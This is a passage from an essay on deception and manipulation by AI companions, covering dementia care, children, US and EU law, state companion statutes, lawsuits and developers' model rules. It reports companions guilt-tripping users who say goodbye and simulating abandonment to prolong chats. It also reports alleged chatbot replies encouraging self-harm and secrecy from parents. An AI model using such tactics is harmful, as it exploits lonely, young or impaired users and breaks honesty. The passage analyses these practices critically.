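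Most people have never been asked what they would want. In the Japanese trial, relatives or guardians signed the consent forms, though staff also checked with residents where they could. Berridge and Turner (2024) tested a tool that helps people with dementia and their care partners decide together about technologies, including companion robots, in *“Let’s Talk Tech” in the Algorithmic Age*. Twenty-nine people living with dementia took part. If nobody asked in time, carers can only consider what the person would have chosen, and the survey by Berridge and colleagues suggests they shouldn't assume the person would have agreed.

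Young children can't consent in advance and have no earlier self to consult, so a parent has to guess what the child will think later. A six-year-old who believes her toy robot is pleased to see her may look back on this as fondly as on Santa Claus. She may mind more if the toy used her affection to get her to do things, or if somebody else was storing the secrets she told it. She is also still learning what friends are like, so a false idea of friendship could affect her for much longer than it would a woman of 90.

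### Whether a good result removes the wrong

As with the interrogator and the hidden bomb, we can test whether deception counts against a method by asking whether a carer should still prefer an honest one that works equally well. Most people in dementia care seem to think so. Even the Newcastle Model recommends using lies sparingly. Nordgren doubts that hiding a GPS tracker in the clothes of someone who wanders could be justified, because a carer or relative could go along on the walks instead. This reasoning makes sense only if the deception counts against hiding the tracker.

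Carers prefer honesty partly because lies get exposed, as the resident with the plastic-eared cat shows, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason. Suppose a dying man asks for his wife, who died long ago, and he will forget the answer within a minute. A nurse could say that his wife is on her way, or ask him how they met. If both would calm him equally well, most people would probably choose the question, even though he would never discover the lie. If only the lie would calm him, the nurse should probably tell it, but its benefit seems to outweigh the wrong rather than remove it.

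Consent is more likely to remove the wrong, because if he has consented, he can no longer complain that others decided what he should believe. And some steering needs no excuse. A robot that mentions the sunshine to get Edith out for a walk may be manipulating her slightly, in Cohen's broad sense of the word, but she would have little to complain about even if the walk did her no good.

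## How laws and developers' rules treat the two

A legislature has to write one rule for everyone who might use an AI companion, whatever each person would have agreed to. Rules about falsehood are easier to write than rules about manipulation. The companion laws in force in December 2026 mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Most rules limiting what a companion may say to keep people talking protect only minors and don't take effect until 2027.

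### Deceptive and unfair practices in American law

The main American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and each word has its own test. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, about something likely to affect what they do. The Commission doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. The test is therefore much broader than Carson's definition, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether a machine can have intentions.

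A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test doesn't require a falsehood, so manipulation fits more naturally under it than under the rule against deception. In a 1980 statement, the Federal Trade Commission said it was concerned with sellers who create or exploit obstacles to consumers' free decisions, but that emotional harm won't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

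Suppose an app tells adults who say goodnight, "After all the time I give you, you're leaving already?" A regulator could argue that this is deceptive because it implies that the companion has given something up. The company would answer that no reasonable adult would believe this about a program, and it would probably win unless its advertising had encouraged the belief. But the Commission judges a practice by its effect on the group the practice targets, so the same line might be deceptive in an app for children.

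The case for unfairness is also weak. In the farewell study, a similar reproach kept people in the app about half a minute longer than a neutral goodbye did, and they could have closed it at any time. Small injuries to many people can add up to a substantial one, but lost half-minutes and hurt feelings are weak evidence of that. A regulator would have a stronger case if heavy users had lost sleep or money, especially if the app charged them by the message. A farewell can therefore be clearly manipulative and still be legal, because the deception test requires a misleading impression and the unfairness test requires an injury.

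In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about AI companions, such as how the companies make money from users' engagement. The Commission did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

### The European ban and its thresholds

The European Union's AI Act names both deception and manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to a timeline from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

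According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to pose as a user's relative. Manipulative techniques are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence or control behaviour, as when a system plays background sounds that make people anxious. This is close to Cohen's distinction between supplying a falsehood and interfering with judgment. The word "objectively" suggests that a system could qualify as manipulative even if nobody planned it, but the Commission says that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. A companion that learned to reproach users because reproaches kept them talking is somewhere between these two cases.

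The Act's thresholds exclude most everyday cases. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or have that as its objective, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act, distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. An extra minute of chat isn't enough. A companion that got an isolated man to spend his savings on virtual gifts would probably meet the thresholds, at least if it had lied to him. If it had only pleaded, the company could say that he was well informed, as Ana's brother was when he gave in to her.

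A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that this ban has the same thresholds as the first. It doesn't require proof that a technique was manipulative or deceptive, so it could protect Edith from a robot that took advantage of her failing memory. Loneliness isn't on the list, so lawyers would have to argue that it counts as a social situation.

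Article 50 imposes a separate duty with no harm threshold. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious from the context, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that summer postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

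The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says that the new duties will reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". That is reasonable to expect for deception but doubtful for manipulation, because Jessie's users knew what she was and stayed. Disclosure also does little for people who can't remember it. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* says that robotic companion pets that imitate real animals would probably need a notice under a draft of the Commission's guidelines. The Swedish resident who kept cat food in her room for her robot cat would soon have forgotten the notice.

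### Disclosure laws in three states

California's first companion law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

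The law mainly addresses deception and puts no limit on guilt, flattery or pleading. Yet the California Legislature's analysis of the bill had described chatbots that message inactive users with lines like "I miss you" to make them feel guilty and come back, and said that this could amount to emotional manipulation.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, takes a similar approach. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and every three hours while it continues. Unlike California's general notice, this one is required even if nobody would be fooled. The law covers systems that remember a user, sustain personal conversations and ask unprompted questions about emotions (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*).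 Emotional behaviour therefore helps determine which products need the notice, but the law doesn't restrict that behaviour.

Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), will go somewhat further from 1 January 2027. Whatever the user's age, companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human ("I'm a real person, you know") or contradicting a notice that it isn't. A notice is required only if a reasonable user would otherwise think the companion was human. It can stay on the screen throughout, or appear once a day and then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

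All three states also require companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. This requirement is probably more important than any of the notices, but it isn't a rule about deception or manipulation.

### Limits on what companions may say to minors

Connecticut's law also has a section on manipulation, which applies when a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18. The company must take measures to prevent "any manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction" by means such as excessive praise, building a romantic bond, encouraging secrecy from parents and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The section also covers simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete an account.

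That last item closely resembles the messages in the farewell study. It would cover "I'll miss you" if the company intended the line to keep a child talking, and the reproach about leaving already, which simulates abandonment. It fits "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" less well, because the companion isn't simulating distress. For that line, a prosecutor would probably rely on a vaguer clause about statements designed to discourage users from taking a break. The teaser kept people longest in the experiment, but the law is least clear about it and clearest about pleading.

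New York has a new law for minors, also effective on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions, and any suggestion that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions. The law also bans features that are "deceptive as to minors", meaning they have a capacity or tendency to deceive even "credulous and unthinking minors", whether or not anyone intended them to. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

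This law is much broader than Connecticut's. It applies to fictional characters as well as real ones, so a chatbot apparently couldn't play a pirate for a 17-year-old who asked it to, even though the teenager wouldn't be confused. It may also affect adults, because companies have to check that users are adults before giving them any of the listed features.

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, will require reasonable measures to stop AI companions from claiming to children that the companions are conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or encouraging emotional reliance. It also covers flattery, but only if excessive and "disproportionate to the context". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including break reminders every three hours. The deletion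 has no start date of its own, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws from 2026 do. If so, the reminders will stop being compulsory six months before anything replaces them.

| Law | What users must be told | Limits on emotional tactics | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | That it is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always | None | 1 January 2026 |
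| New York companion law | That it is not human, daily and every three hours | None | November 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | That it is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; no claims to be human | Minors only | 1 January 2027 |
| New York law for minors | No separate notice; no suggestion of being human or having human emotions | Minors only | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Age-appropriate notices for minors, repeated in long conversations | Minors only | 1 July 2027 |

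Assistive systems are mostly exempt from these limits. Connecticut exempts chatbots used only to support patients or residents in a care facility, as long as nobody markets them to consumers as companions. It also exempts systems used solely for health support, including medication reminders, if they don't pose as human, use human-like features or aim to meet social needs. A device that tells Edith it's eight o'clock would be exempt, but one that sighs when she refuses her medication might not be, because the sigh could count as a human-like feature.

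Critics say much of this wording is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* questions terms in Connecticut's law such as "inappropriate emotional dependence". Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Forum, called several categories in New York's law broad or undefined. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her question is fair, because the ban on flattery doesn't specify whether a chatbot may praise a child's drawing.

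### What states have accused companies of

States have also sued under their general consumer protection laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026. The charges include deceptively presenting an unsafe product as harmless entertainment, and manipulating children through characters that drew them into confiding and then exploited this.

*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes previously redacted details that the state released in October. One character allegedly called a user who was worried about their weight "a whale" and recommended not eating for a week or two. Another allegedly suggested that a user who was thinking of cutting themselves try different places. Neither deception nor manipulation captures what is worst about these exchanges. The replies weren't obviously meant to mislead users or keep them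 online, and they would be just as dangerous from an honest source that put no pressure on anyone.

The complaint doesn't give the users' ages, though it states that some were children. The circumstances of the conversations are also unclear. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors. The court had not ruled on these allegations when Oberoi reported them. Since then, the company's bankruptcy and sale have made it harder to predict what a ruling would achieve.

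In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Their main charge of deception, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), is that OpenAI's own statements misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The Arizona Attorney General's Office makes the same charge in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states also allege that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. Arizona adds that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

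The charge about safety testing is easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew, and doesn't have to decide whether a program can pretend to feel compassion. But a state could win on that charge without changing anything ChatGPT says to a lonely teenager, if OpenAI responded only by describing its testing more accurately.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that outside experts review its policies. It also says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. In August it introduced a version for teenagers, and all the incidents in the complaints may date from before then. No court has made findings on the complaints' claims or OpenAI's replies.

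### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules can cover what the law leaves out, including the treatment of adults. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, deception means trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Unlike Carson's definition, this counts failed attempts and makes an exception for consent. If Edith had agreed in advance to let a robot call her tablet a vitamin, the robot wouldn't be deceiving her in Anthropic's sense, though it would be in Carson's.

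Anthropic defines manipulation as trying to influence people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. This is the old idea that doesn't fit guilt trips. Its rule that Claude should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant is more useful, and very close to Noggle's account. The reproach about leaving fails this test because the companion has given up nothing. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The teaser would show this sign, but a guilt trip as open as the mother's might not.

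Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not mislead users, either by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change users' understanding. Carson's silent tax adviser would break this rule. But OpenAI treats honesty as a default that explicit instructions can override within limits, while Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie, even to be kind.

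The Model Spec does not formally define manipulation. It forbids a model to steer users toward the model's own agenda, and gives psychological manipulation as one way of doing so. This leaves a gap, since a companion that tries to keep users from leaving is usually serving its maker's agenda. A separate rule partly fills the gap by telling models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. That rule concerns the result, so it can apply whether the model used lies, guilt or just warmth.

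Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt role-play from their honesty rules. Anthropic's rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it speaks as a character in a story the user has set up. But Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even if a company has given it another name and personality. OpenAI also lets its models play characters, though not in immersive romantic role-play with users under 18.

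An exemption for fiction doesn't excuse pressure on a user who has stopped role-playing. Anthropic covers this in a separate rule, which bars companies that build products on Claude from using it to manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions. Neither developer's rules bind companies that build companions on other models, and a rule in a training document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

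### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of nudges, argues in his 2025 book *Manipulation* for a more general remedy, a right not to be manipulated. By manipulation he means, roughly, trickery that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and choose for themselves. Such a right could cover tactics that escape fraud law because they involve no false statement.

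One objection to banning manipulation is that the concept is too vague to enforce. People who risk a penalty should be able to know beforehand what the law forbids, and philosophers still disagree about whether flattery and guilt trips are manipulative. If manipulation is a cluster concept, as Cohen thinks, two honest judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same farewell message from an AI companion. A broad ban might also lead companies to remove harmless warmth from their companions to be safe.

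Sunstein takes this objection seriously. He thinks a moral right can be broad, but a legal right should begin with the worst practices, particularly those that take people's money or time without their real consent. Hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions are typical examples. He has compared such practices to theft. The comparison fits an app that charges a user for one more message after she has tried to leave. It fits less well when a free app delays her by half a minute, though the app does take time she hadn't agreed to give.

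A vague term can still work in law. "Unfair" and "negligent" are vague, and regulators and courts have made them workable by deciding cases. "Manipulative" has had much less of this treatment, and courts would have to start with cases that most people already agree about. Connecticut's list is a sensible way to begin. It fairly clearly bars a companion from acting abandoned when a child says goodnight, and that can be enforced without settling what manipulation is. But companies can look for tactics that aren't on the list, and the teaser may already be one. A regulator with the power to add to the list could respond without waiting for a new statute. New York's attorney general has such a power for features that simulate a relationship or deceive minors.
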